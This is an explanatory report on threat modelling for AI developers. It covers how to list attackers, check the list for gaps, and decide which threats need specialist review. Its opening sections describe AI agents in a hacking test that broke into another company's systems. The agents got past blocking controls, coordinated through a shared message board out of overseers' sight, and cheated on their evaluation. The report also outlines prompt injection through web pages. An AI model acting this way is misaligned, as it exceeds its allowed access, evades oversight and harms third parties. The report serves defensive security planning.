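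Even so, the agents behaved like attackers. Nobody had told them to break into Hugging Face, they recognised that it was off limits, and when a control blocked them, they tried something else. They had nothing against the company, but attackers don't need a grudge, as when a student breaks into a school office to steal an exam paper.

### Hijacked, steered and cheating agents

When an agent does something harmful, the analyst can usually classify it by asking whose goal the harmful step served.

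An outsider might hide an instruction in a web page telling any AI agent that reads it to send back the company's salary list. If ExampleCo's agent reads the page and obeys, the outsider is the attacker and the hidden text is the attack vector. The agent is like an employee who falls for a phishing email, so it belongs on the list of insiders but isn't an attacker. The best protection is to limit what the agent can open or send after it reads material from strangers.

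An employee can also misuse an agent. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives the example of a malicious insider who gets a well-behaved model to hand its own weights to a foreign government. The employee is the attacker and the agent is a tool, but the agent may extend the employee's access. One of the 840 ExampleCo staff who can't open the weights might be able to instruct an agent that can. The analyst should therefore assume that each employee has the access of every agent that takes their instructions. Planting a secret loyalty is similar, except that the attacker gives the instruction during training.

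When an agent cheats to score well, no person wants the harmful step. In the July incident, OpenAI wanted an accurate measurement, and the agent's attack ruined it. A threat model that lists only people as attackers would omit the attacker in that incident.

Agents that take orders from other agents are harder to classify. About a quarter of the agents in METR's sample joined the attack partly because another agent assigned them work or because the agents had divided the labour. Viewed alone, each resembles the agent that obeyed a stranger's web page. But the orders came from other agents, mostly copies of the same model, that were trying to cheat on the same test, so the analyst should treat the whole group as the attacker.

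### Does the label excuse the developer?

Some critics think talk of AI attackers is false and convenient. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says the company benefits from suggesting that its models have autonomy or intent, because it can avoid responsibility while making its products look unstoppable. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that if lawmakers think the problem is an overpowerful machine, they will require kill switches, when they should require incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to third parties.

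OpenAI's report supports much of this. Its agents had been leaving each other messages on the internal service since May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, and they advised that the run didn't need to stop. Agents crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed the tests three days later, while the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Training had also sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions, and this behaviour became more common during part of it, so whatever motive the agents had probably came from OpenAI's methods.

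Agents still count as attackers when a developer has been negligent, just as someone who empties an unlocked vault is still a thief. Klonick writes that someone "left the door open", but the agents also got past safeguards that OpenAI thought would hold. Listing agents as attackers in advance should make it harder for a developer to avoid blame, because it can't later call the attack unforeseeable. The critics are more persuasive about what companies say after an incident, when "the model went rogue" can distract from who ignored the alert.

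The analyst also doesn't need a theory of machine minds. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by how far an agent overreached and how much it concealed. The grade still partly depends on intent, because it reflects how far the agent *knowingly* went, but an investigator can judge that from what the agent did, what its instructions allowed and whether its reasoning mentioned the limits.

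OpenAI called the incident an outlier, caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It may be an outlier in scale, but agents at other companies have done similar things. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations, also during hacking tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has recorded dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. These cases are enough to justify including AI systems on the list of attackers, though nobody can yet use them to estimate how often such incidents happen.

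### What changes in the threat model

ExampleCo's analyst should list agents by what they can reach, and list agents separately if they run the same model under different instructions. An agent being tested with its safeguards off needs its own entry, even if the test environment is supposed to be sealed, because an attack can start inside that environment.

The analyst also can't assume that copies of a model act independently. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% joined the attack, which no company would expect of its staff. If an agent proposes exporting the weights, a person or a different model should have to approve it. A person or a different model should also do the monitoring, given how GPT-5.6 Sol judged its fellow agents. Any service that several agents can write to may become a way for them to communicate.

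ExampleCo needs rules for stopping agents so that nobody has to make that judgement under pressure. Pistillo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access and how to contain it. ExampleCo could halt a run automatically if an unexplained administrator account appears or if agents that should be isolated exchange messages. This would sometimes interrupt harmless work. But on 11 July, hundreds of agents turned to the attack within about eight hours of one agent finding a way to read Hugging Face's files, and the alert that led OpenAI to connect the two events came eight days later.

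The list of outside attackers also grows, because another developer's agents could attack ExampleCo without having any interest in it. The Cloud Security Alliance compares the incident to an industrial accident that harms people downwind, since Hugging Face had not agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's test. If ExampleCo excludes its own agents from its threat model, it has to list the companies those agents could reach over the internet among those bearing the risk.

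## How to check a list of attackers for gaps

ExampleCo's list now includes hackers, rivals, its own staff, its evaluators, the administrators at its cloud hosts, the chief executive and its AI agents. The analyst overlooked several of these at first and may still be overlooking others. Attackers excluded on purpose are easy to review because someone wrote down the reason, but attackers nobody thought of are harder to find.

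### Three meanings of "complete"

Someone who calls a list of attackers complete may mean that its categories cover every possible case. For example, "insider" and "outsider" cover everyone, because ExampleCo has either given an attacker access or it hasn't. Such a list isn't much help, because it doesn't identify any specific attackers.

Finer categories are more useful but less certain to cover everything. *ADMIn*, by Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, divides "all possible threats" to AI-based software into attacks on data, models and inputs. An engineer copying the weights onto a drive would count as an attack on models. But the paper's description of model theft mostly concerns attackers who work out a model's parameters from its inputs and outputs, so an analyst could tick off the category without thinking of the engineer. Sorting threats by target also doesn't prompt anyone to ask who the attacker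 is.

"Complete" can also mean that the analyst has gone through every part of a system diagram. A colleague can check this by comparing the list with the diagram. But if the diagram doesn't show ExampleCo's backups, nobody will ask who could copy one. Diagrams of machines and data flows also leave out reporting lines, so they won't show that the chief executive can replace the head of security.

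Having no gaps can also mean that the list includes every kind of attacker in known incidents. You can check this too, but the record of incidents leaves out attacks that nobody detected or reported, and attacks that nobody has tried yet. In early 2026, a list could have covered every public incident and still left out an attacker made up of hundreds of another company's AI agents working together.

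Each check compares the list with something people made, whether categories, a diagram or a record, and the analyst can't prove that this has no gaps of its own. For example, the list may cover everything in a diagram that leaves out part of the company. All three checks are still worth doing, because they tend to miss different things.

### What trained analysts miss

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured how much people miss when they use STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat. Over two years, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed the design of a system for publishing newspapers online. They worked from Microsoft's catalogue of specific threats and had instructions to consider insiders as well as outsiders. Two experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system and checked each team's report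 against them.

The experts calculated *precision*, the share of reported threats that were correct, and *recall*, the share of applicable threats that the team reported. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36, so on average the teams missed nearly two thirds of the applicable threats. In the third year, 16 more students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their precision was 0.76 and their recall 0.31.

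Results varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its analysis, though it also reported 15 incorrect ones, the most of any team. Another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more time didn't find more threats. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting, and thought the number of threats had overwhelmed them. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that found the search harder tended to find more threats, perhaps because they better understood the size of the task.

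The recall of 0.36 probably overstates the share of all threats to the system that the students found. The experts accepted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, so they would have counted a real threat that wasn't in the catalogue as a mistake. Professionals might do better than students, although these students had three lectures and a supervised session, while most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly had at most two hours of training in threat modelling.

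Even so, the checklist seems better than nothing. In the third year, the four teams wrote access rules for the system before they used STRIDE. None thought about who could delete information, and all assumed that users would log in somehow. After using STRIDE, they proposed measures such as watching for password guessing, and some wanted to encrypt stored data in case an insider got round the access rules. Four teams are too few to prove much, and they had also had more time to think by then.

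*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes a larger comparison by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. More than 250 people took part, from novices to professionals. Each team learned one method and used it on an aircraft-maintenance app or a drone, then learned another method and used it on the other system. The researchers compared the results with the types of threat that professionals had identified.

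| Method | How a team uses it | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Goes through the parts of the system with six categories of threat | Results varied greatly between teams |
| Security Cards | Brainstorms with cards about the attacker's motives, resources and methods, and the harm to people | Teams found the most types of threat, but results varied substantially |
| Persona non Grata | Invents detailed attackers, then works out what they would target and how | Teams covered a narrower range, but their results were the most consistent |

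No method led teams to report most of the valid threats. Teams using some methods never found certain types of threat. These gaps are worse than scattered omissions, because adding more teams with the same method wouldn't help. Some methods also produced many types of threat that the professionals hadn't listed. Mead says these may be false alarms or just unusual threats, so the professionals' list may have had gaps too.

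Both experiments counted threats, not attackers, so they don't show how often an analyst forgets a whole kind of attacker. But they are good evidence that a team can follow a sound method, report mostly real threats and still miss most of the threats that exist.

### Letting AI write the list

AI can produce a threat model much faster than a team of people, but tests so far mostly measure the quality of what it writes. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon Web Services in which AI agents read an application's source code, write down the threats and break each attack into steps. In a test on seven sample applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of AI raters scored the threats, attack steps and proposed safeguards between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1.

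Those scores don't include recall, because nobody had a full list of the threats to compare with. Leo and colleagues know that AI judges can be lenient and can favour output like their own, so they added a checker that could only lower a score. But a judge that shares the system's blind spots has no basis for lowering its score when both miss a threat. Leo and colleagues also assume that attackers come from outside and that the user trusts the AI provider. If ExampleCo's analyst ran the system on the company's code, the list might well omit both ExampleCo's own engineers and the AI provider.

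*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting 5G phone network threats into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not by enough to be reliable. Stronger models may well do better, but classifying a supplied threat is a different task from noticing a missing one.

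AI is still useful as an easy extra check. The analyst should explicitly ask it to consider insiders, partner firms and AI providers, and judge it by the attackers it adds to the list, since its approval of the list is much weaker evidence.

### Crossing access, stage, intent and capability

An analyst can look for missing attackers by drawing a grid and trying to fill each cell. The analyst's first attempt, below, plots the type of access an attacker has against the stages of a model's life.

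| Stage | Access from ExampleCo | Access through a partner | No access granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Staff who prepare the data | *Empty* | People who publish poisoned web pages |
| Training | Engineers, executives, AI agents | Administrators at the cloud hosts | Hackers, foreign agencies |
| Testing | Evaluators, agents with their safeguards off | *Empty* | Hackers who break into an evaluator |
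| Serving customers | Customers, staff with access to the weights | Administrators at the cloud hosts | Gangs with stolen passwords |
| Retiring the model | *Empty* | *Empty* | *Empty* |

For each empty cell, the analyst must either name an attacker or write down why none belongs there. Someone who runs the systems should check each reason, because it can be true and still not justify the empty cell. For example, ExampleCo doesn't buy data from other firms, but that doesn't justify leaving the cell for gathering data empty. The data sits on rented computers, so administrators at the cloud hosts could alter it.

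The people who maintain the evaluators' computers could go in the empty cell for testing. ExampleCo has never dealt with them, and they may be able to read whatever the evaluators can.

The last row reveals the most missing attackers. When ExampleCo stops selling an old model, its weights stay in backups and are still worth stealing. The first cell is for the staff who manage the backups, the second is for the technicians who remove old drives at the cloud hosts, and the third is for anyone who buys a drive that wasn't wiped properly.

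The analyst can then ask what each group might want and how skilled its members are. If there are four kinds of intent (money, conviction or grievance, fear, and an AI agent's pursuit of its task) and two levels of skill (ordinary and expert), the 15 cells in the grid produce 120 combinations. Checking each for five minutes would take ten hours, which is feasible once or twice a year.

Some combinations that sound absurd should still get the full five minutes. One example is an AI agent that has no access to ExampleCo, no grudge against it and no instructions to attack it. The same was true of Hugging Face and the agents that broke into it in July 2026. Other combinations are empty, such as threatening an AI agent's family, because it has none.

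Skill affects who belongs in a cell. Encrypting the weights while the model runs might stop an ordinary technician but not an expert, so the analyst should repeat this part of the exercise, along with the cost-benefit test, after every new safeguard.

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, applied the same method to published attacks on language models. They took 932 papers and sorted the attacks on deployed models into a grid of four targets and six techniques. Five of the 24 cells were empty. They judged that three of these were plausible attacks missing from the literature, while the other two would require an attacker to get past two layers of defence at once. The three plausible attacks matter more to a defender because they may appear at any time.

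They then checked which of the 24 cells three well-known sets of safety tests covered. The tests covered at most six. None of them included an attempt to disrupt the service, although researchers had published attacks that do this by making a model generate up to 46 times as much text.

A grid can only reveal missing combinations of the values on its axes. If the only intents listed are money and espionage, every cell can have a name in it and the coerced employee will still be missing. Privacy threat modeling has had the same problem. LINDDUN, a widely used method, sorts privacy threats into seven categories, but Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) point out in *PriMod4AI* that it doesn't cover attacks on the trained model itself, such as working out whether a particular person's records were in the training data. An analyst using only those categories could fill the whole grid and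 still miss these attacks. To cover them, *PriMod4AI* adds a second collection of threats drawn from about 30 sources.

### Comparing the list with published taxonomies

The analyst can test both the entries and the axes against several published lists. NIST AI 100-2 sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques. OWASP, a software-security foundation, publishes top-ten lists of risks for language models and AI agents. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from many other frameworks and records whether a person or an AI system caused each one, whether it was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after release.

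Cisco's list has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 narrower variants. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) also rates three of the other lists.

| Subject | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | No | Partial | No |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Whole life of the system | Partial | Yes | Partial |
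| Multiple agents and tools | No | Partial | Partial |
| Images, audio and other media | No | Partial | No |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Cisco sells security products and rated its own list "yes" on every row, so its ratings of rivals need some caution. The ratings also date from December 2025, and the publishers may have updated their lists since. The pattern is still plausible because the publishers had different aims. A top-ten list leaves things out by design, and NIST states that its terms aren't meant to be exhaustive.

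None of these rows concerns who the attacker is. ExampleCo could cover all six subjects without listing its chief executive or the technicians at its cloud hosts as possible attackers. The MIT repository is more helpful because it distinguishes between people and AI systems, so an analyst using it would think to add the company's agents.

The analyst should therefore ask, for each entry in a published list, who on ExampleCo's list of attackers would do it. One of Cisco's objectives is "communication compromise", which includes altering messages between an AI system and its users or between agents. At ExampleCo, the contractor who maintains the agents' shared service could do this. If no attacker on ExampleCo's list fits an entry, either the entry doesn't apply to ExampleCo or an attacker is missing.

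It is better to write the first draft before reading any of these lists. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework from weights to know-how, they used no other framework as a structure, to avoid anchoring on earlier assumptions. Agreement between published lists is weaker evidence than it seems, since several draw on the same research papers. Two lists can also look more different than they are because they use different names. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for one well-known attack.

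### Replaying past incidents

To replay an incident, the analyst puts ExampleCo in the victim's place and asks whether the list would have included the attacker. Incidents from outside the AI industry reveal the most, because people who work in AI already know the industry's famous ones.

A good example is Mead's persona Mike, based on Vitek Boden. In 2000 Boden hacked the control system of Maroochy Shire, an Australian local authority, and released sewage. In Mead's version, Mike installs radio-controlled sewage equipment for a contractor. He leaves, applies for a job with the authority and is rejected. He then steals a control computer and a radio from his former employer, switches off the alarms and makes the pumps release sewage, hoping that everyone will think it is a malfunction.

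ExampleCo's list includes its own former staff and the contractor, but not people who used to work for the contractor. Someone in Mike's position could know ExampleCo's systems well and still have a working login, and ExampleCo might not know they had left the contractor.

The table replays four cases against the 900 names in ExampleCo's staff directory.

| Incident | Likely attacker | Equivalent at ExampleCo | In the directory? |
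|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of Google's AI files, from 2022 | Engineer building his own business | One of the 900 staff | Yes |
| Sewage release, 2000 | Former employee of a contractor | Someone who has left the contractor | No |
| Leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, 2023 | Probably an approved outside researcher | An evaluator's employee | No |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Another company's AI agents | Agents run by a rival or a customer | No |

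The analyst shouldn't test a list against the incidents used to write it. A list that includes engineers who steal because of the Google case will pass when tested against that case. ExampleCo could write the list from incidents up to the end of 2025 and then test it against those from 2026. If several of the new incidents involve a kind of attacker that the list lacks, the next year will probably bring more attackers that it lacks.

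Replaying incidents also helps the analyst find similar attackers. After using the sewage case to add the contractor's former employee to ExampleCo's list, the analyst can check whether former employees of the hosts and the evaluators should be added too.

### Deciding what counts as a separate entry

Teams have to agree on what counts as one threat before they can compare lists. Bribing an engineer and bribing a cloud administrator could be one entry or two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues faced this problem with their 44 attack vectors, and used a five-part test. They asked whether each vector:

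1. directly helps an attacker get at the know-how;
2. is feasible, or has evidence behind it;
3. requires different safeguards from the other vectors;
4. differs from the vectors in the earlier RAND report on weights, or needs changing to fit know-how;
5. is one that security professionals can clearly tell apart from the rest.

ExampleCo should list the two bribes separately because they need different safeguards. Requiring a second approval for exports stops the engineer, but not an administrator who controls the machine. The fourth part is specific to RAND's project, so ExampleCo can replace it with a check for duplicates.

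Requiring attacks to be feasible can remove threats too early, since someone may judge an attack infeasible only because it hasn't happened. ExampleCo should keep rejected entries on a separate list, with the reason for each rejection, and review them every year.

The test can also expose a gap in RAND's catalogue. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues coded their workshop notes, they used a code for a misaligned AI system that takes data out. But none of the 44 vectors involves an AI system stealing know-how on its own initiative. The catalogue does cover AI tools that reveal secrets by accident or because an attacker has tampered with the training data.

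An agent that copies research files on its own seems to pass the test. It gets directly at the know-how, and the July 2026 incident suggests that it is feasible. Stopping it also requires different safeguards from those used against human thieves. The omission is understandable because the workshop took place in May 2025, before that incident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the catalogue isn't exhaustive and that companies should treat it as a starting point.

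Experts asked for safeguards that had no counterpart in the earlier report, which helped reveal six new vectors. ExampleCo can use the same method by asking which attacker each requested safeguard would stop. For example, if a researcher wants blinds on the meeting-room windows and no attacker on the list would look in, the list is missing an attacker.

### Expert panels and gap scores

Outside experts can find omissions and judge whether the safeguards are strong enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recruited 20 experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop while the others took part remotely. The experts gave yes-or-no judgements on whether each attack was feasible for attackers at each of RAND's five levels, and whether the proposed safeguards would work. The researchers then combined these judgements and converted them to a five-point scale.

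They then calculated *gap scores* by comparing the feasibility of attacks with the strength of the matching safeguards. In an invented example, the panel gives a bribe by an OC3 attacker 4 out of 5 for feasibility and the matching safeguards 2 out of 5 for strength. The gap of 2 suggests that the safeguards are too weak. If the scores were reversed, the company might be spending too much on safeguards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used such gaps to adjust what each security level requires.

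Experts rate only the attack vectors on the list, so gap scores can't reveal a missing one. The researchers therefore also asked participants and people from the Frontier Model Forum to point out missing or redundant vectors.

The choice of experts affects what a panel notices. This panel included three specialists in human spying but only one each in supply-chain attacks, AI research and AI safety. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worthwhile, while most of those with an intelligence background thought them essential. A company that recruited only one of these groups could get a unanimous answer and might wrongly assume it was reliable.

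### Estimating what two teams missed

Suppose ExampleCo asks two teams to list threats without seeing each other's work. Team A finds 40, Team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Together they found 50 different threats (40 + 30 − 20). The overlap gives a rough idea of how many threats both teams missed.

Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch another batch and see what share has marks. Here Team A's list plays the part of the marked fish. Team B found 20 of Team A's 40 threats, so Team B seems to find about half of the threats that exist. Since it found 30, there should be about 60:

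total ≈ (A × B) ÷ shared = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

The teams have found 50, so they have probably missed about 10.

The estimate is imprecise with numbers this small. If there really are 60 threats, the teams could easily share 17 or 23 of them by chance. An overlap of 17 would imply about 71 threats, with 18 missed, and an overlap of 23 would imply about 52, with 5 missed.

Matching the lists also takes care. If the teams used different names for five of the 20 shared threats and nobody noticed, the overlap would seem to be 15, and the estimate would rise to 80 threats, with 25 missed. This is another reason to agree in advance on what counts as one threat.

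The method also assumes that the teams looked for the same kinds of threats and worked independently. If ExampleCo had told Team A to cover outsiders and Team B to cover staff, their lists might share only two threats, and the formula would give a total of 600, which is far too high. If the teams had discussed their findings, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

### When both teams have the same blind spot

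Independent teams can still overlook the same threats, which is a more serious problem because you can't detect it from their lists. Suppose there are 90 threats, but 30 involve executives, and neither team considers executives because both report to the chief executive. The teams search the other 60 and, as before, find 40 and 30 threats, with 20 in common. The formula still estimates 60 threats in total, with 10 missed, but the teams have missed 40.

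The estimate can be too low even if both teams have some chance of finding every threat. Suppose there are 100 threats, 50 obvious and 50 obscure. Team A finds 70% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones, which makes 40. Team B finds 50% and 10%, which makes 30. On average they will share about 18, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives a total of about 67 threats, with about 15 missed by both teams, when they have actually missed about 48.

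Shared blind spots seem to be common. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 systems that let users control what their AI agents may do. Six had no threat model, and only one of the other 15 treated the agent's provider as a possible attacker, although users have good reason to wonder what the provider could do. Some of the other 14 teams may have considered the provider and left it out on purpose. But if ExampleCo compared the lists of any two of those 14 teams, the estimate would not include the provider.

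The experiments give mixed evidence on this point. Scandariato and colleagues found no threat that teams consistently missed, which suggests that omissions within a catalogue are fairly random and that a second team would catch many of them. But Mead's results suggest that people using the same method can all miss the same type of threat. The analyst should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum, and keep searching if it is high without taking a low estimate as a good reason to stop.

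ExampleCo can make the estimate more trustworthy by making the second team different from the first. If Team A consists of security engineers who used STRIDE, Team B could include a researcher, someone from personnel, a former intelligence officer and a customer, and use invented attackers instead. Team B should report to the outside directors, so that its members can name the chief executive as a possible attacker. Two copies of the same AI model wouldn't count as two teams. If Team B lists a kind of attacker that Team A never considered, ExampleCo should add it to the grid as a new value and go through the cells again.

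## Which threats need specialist review before design

ExampleCo's analyst now has a list of attackers, but for some threats it is too early to design safeguards, because the design team lacks the facts or the legal right to look for them. In a *specialist review*, people with knowledge, clearance or legal authority that the design team lacks examine a threat before anyone designs a safeguard against it. An audit or a red-team exercise usually comes later and tests existing defences.

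### Why the order matters

ExampleCo can rewrite a filter on its model's answers in a few weeks. Moving its servers to another building, vetting staff it has already hired or replacing its hardware suppliers takes much longer. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, protecting know-how against the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and compartmentalised supply chains. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

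The last month when a review is still useful is the month when ExampleCo needs the protection, minus the time for the review and the time to put the measure in place. Suppose ExampleCo wants to be ready for state attackers by January 2029 and each review takes three months. The other times below are invented.

| Measure | Time to put in place | Last month to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the model's answers | 2 months | August 2028 |
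| Vetting the 60 people with access to the weights | 9 months | January 2028 |
| New hardware suppliers | 15 months | July 2027 |
| Isolated building | 30 months | April 2026 |

By December 2026, ExampleCo can no longer take advice on the building and still finish on time. It will have to either accept a later date or choose a building without advice and risk having to rebuild.

The design team can't always look up the answer in a standard. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, compared the 126 measures at RAND's levels SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. Several measures had no detailed standard, including the four independent layers of security that SL4 requires.

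### Five reasons to send a threat out

No official guidance lists tests for deciding which threats to send for specialist review. The five tests below generalise from particular cases, each showing a way a competent design team can be the wrong group to decide.

| Reason | Reviewer | What the reviewer receives | What the reviewer returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous details:** the facts could help someone build a weapon, or are classified | A weapons laboratory or nuclear agency | The model, on a secure system | Warning signs that the company may see |
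| **Illegal test:** checking for the harm could be a crime | A lawyer, then an authorised tester | The test plan, then the model | Whether the model can produce the material, without the material |
| **Secret facts:** intelligence services know things the company can't find out | A security agency | A description of the assets and building plans | Who is likely to attack and how, without the sources |
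| **Rights:** the safeguard intrudes on people's lives | Employment and privacy lawyers, staff representatives, sometimes a vetting agency | The proposed checks and the jobs they cover | Legal limits, and perhaps a pass or fail for each person |
| **Suspect in charge:** the design team answers to a possible attacker | Someone the outside directors appoint | A list of who can change each safeguard | Findings that go to the directors |

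Only some of this is compulsory. Criminal law restricts testing for abuse images, and a nuclear operator must prepare for the attackers that the state describes. Work between AI developers and weapons agencies has been voluntary, and Mitch and colleagues' proposals on intelligence and vetting are recommendations to the US government. The advice to apply all five tests, and to do so before design, is an inference.

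### Nuclear weapons

A company that wants its model to refuse dangerous nuclear questions has to know which ones are dangerous, but the experts who know may not be allowed to tell it. In April 2024 Anthropic became the first leading developer to work on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. Agency staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of successive Claude models in a secure environment. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a summary of a magazine article, identifies that environment as an Amazon cloud system approved for Top Secret work.

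Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a list the agency wrote of signs that separate talk of building weapons from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. Neither side could share its real data, because the agency had secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users, so Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial conversations from the agency's examples. The agency then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

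In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2% of all conversations correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test conversations were harmful. The share among real users is tiny. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real case. A small test could easily miss a 1% false alarm rate.

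Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of its real traffic. News from the Middle East prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

The agency's review came before the safeguard, but Anthropic was already selling Claude when the work began, so customers used it for over a year without this classifier. A developer that starts earlier could have the list ready by the release date.

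Biological and chemical threats also need specialist review before design, even when the facts involved are unclassified. Much of the relevant science is public, and the hard part for an attacker is picking out the right pieces. A thorough list of questions the model must not answer would help an attacker do that. ExampleCo's engineers should therefore not write such a list without specialists, or keep it where all 900 staff can read it.

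### Child sexual abuse material

Suppose ExampleCo plans to add image generation and wants to know whether users could make the model produce child sexual abuse material. If a tester asks the model for this material and the safeguards fail, the tester has created an illegal image. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test for this, and so can't check whether their safeguards work.

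The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this problem by letting ministers give authorised testers a defence. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make regulations, both Houses of Parliament approve them and ministers authorise a tester. Ministers may charge fees and attach conditions, and may make breaking those conditions a crime punishable by a fine. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the testers could be AI developers or charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks abuse images online. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) adds that a group would work to prevent leaks of illegal material and support testers who are distressed by the work.

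The Act also makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to adapt, possess or supply a model built to produce such images. The July 2026 version of the Act's text gave no start date for this offence. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence is aimed at offenders, not at ordinary developers whose models they misuse. But a researcher has to possess one of these models to study it, so the testing defence can cover possession too.

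Companies have a further reason to ask a lawyer first. Since 29 June, a company also commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. If ExampleCo's head of safety ordered an unauthorised test in Britain, both the manager and ExampleCo could face prosecution.

The NSPCC, a British children's charity, supports the law but wants testing to be mandatory, according to The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery*. The charity has a point, because a developer that cares little about the problem is unlikely to apply for permission to test for it.

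Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Stanford researchers have urged the US Congress to let companies test for this material without fear of prosecution. The problem is broader for outside testers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that company promises and Justice Department policy give some protection to people who look for flaws in ordinary software, but people who test AI models have nothing comparable.

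*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to judge, without generating any images, whether someone has specialised an image model for abuse material. The researchers developed it with legal adult content, after using detection software to remove anything that might show a child. They promised to delete the adult datasets on publication. The method suits a website that hosts thousands of models uploaded by strangers. It is less useful to ExampleCo, which knows it hasn't specialised its model and wants to know what a determined user could make it produce.

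If ExampleCo's lawyer says no and no authorised tester is available, the team can still screen the training images, block requests and delay the feature. The team would be designing without knowing how well the safeguards work, and should record that in the threat model.

### State attackers

ExampleCo can count the phishing emails it receives, but it can't tell whether a foreign intelligence service has decided to spend five years targeting it. Intelligence agencies may know, and Mitch and colleagues describe two ways they can share this information. An agency can write a *tearline*, a declassified extract that gives the warning without revealing how the agency learned of the threat. Or it can give security clearances to a few employees, who can then be told more but can't repeat it to most colleagues and must discuss it in secure rooms.

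People in the industry told Mitch and colleagues that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies had too many agencies to deal with. One complained that the information was mostly short-lived technical data, which companies can often get elsewhere, with too little analysis to guide executives. A list of suspicious internet addresses helps a team monitor its network today but doesn't help anyone choose a building. Before design, ExampleCo needs to know whether states are targeting AI developers, how seriously, and whether they prefer hacking, recruiting staff or tampering with hardware.

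US agencies have given warnings of this general kind to other industries. In 2023, for example, several agencies alerted companies to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that was targeting critical infrastructure. For AI developers, Mitch and colleagues propose a regular exchange:

1. An intelligence agency writes a tearline about a campaign against AI developers.
2. One lead agency sends it to the developers' security teams.
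3. The teams search their own systems and report what they find, even if they find nothing.
4. The lead agency combines the reports, removes the companies' names and passes them back to the intelligence agency.
5. Developers that found signs of the campaign get more detail.

A developer can easily neglect to report that a search found nothing, but without that report the agency can't tell whether the developer searched or ignored the message.

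Choosing the lead agency is difficult. The US government's AI Safety Institute, which had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, was an obvious candidate. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Mitch and colleagues think the cybersecurity agency CISA or the National Security Agency might handle intelligence better, though each has drawbacks.

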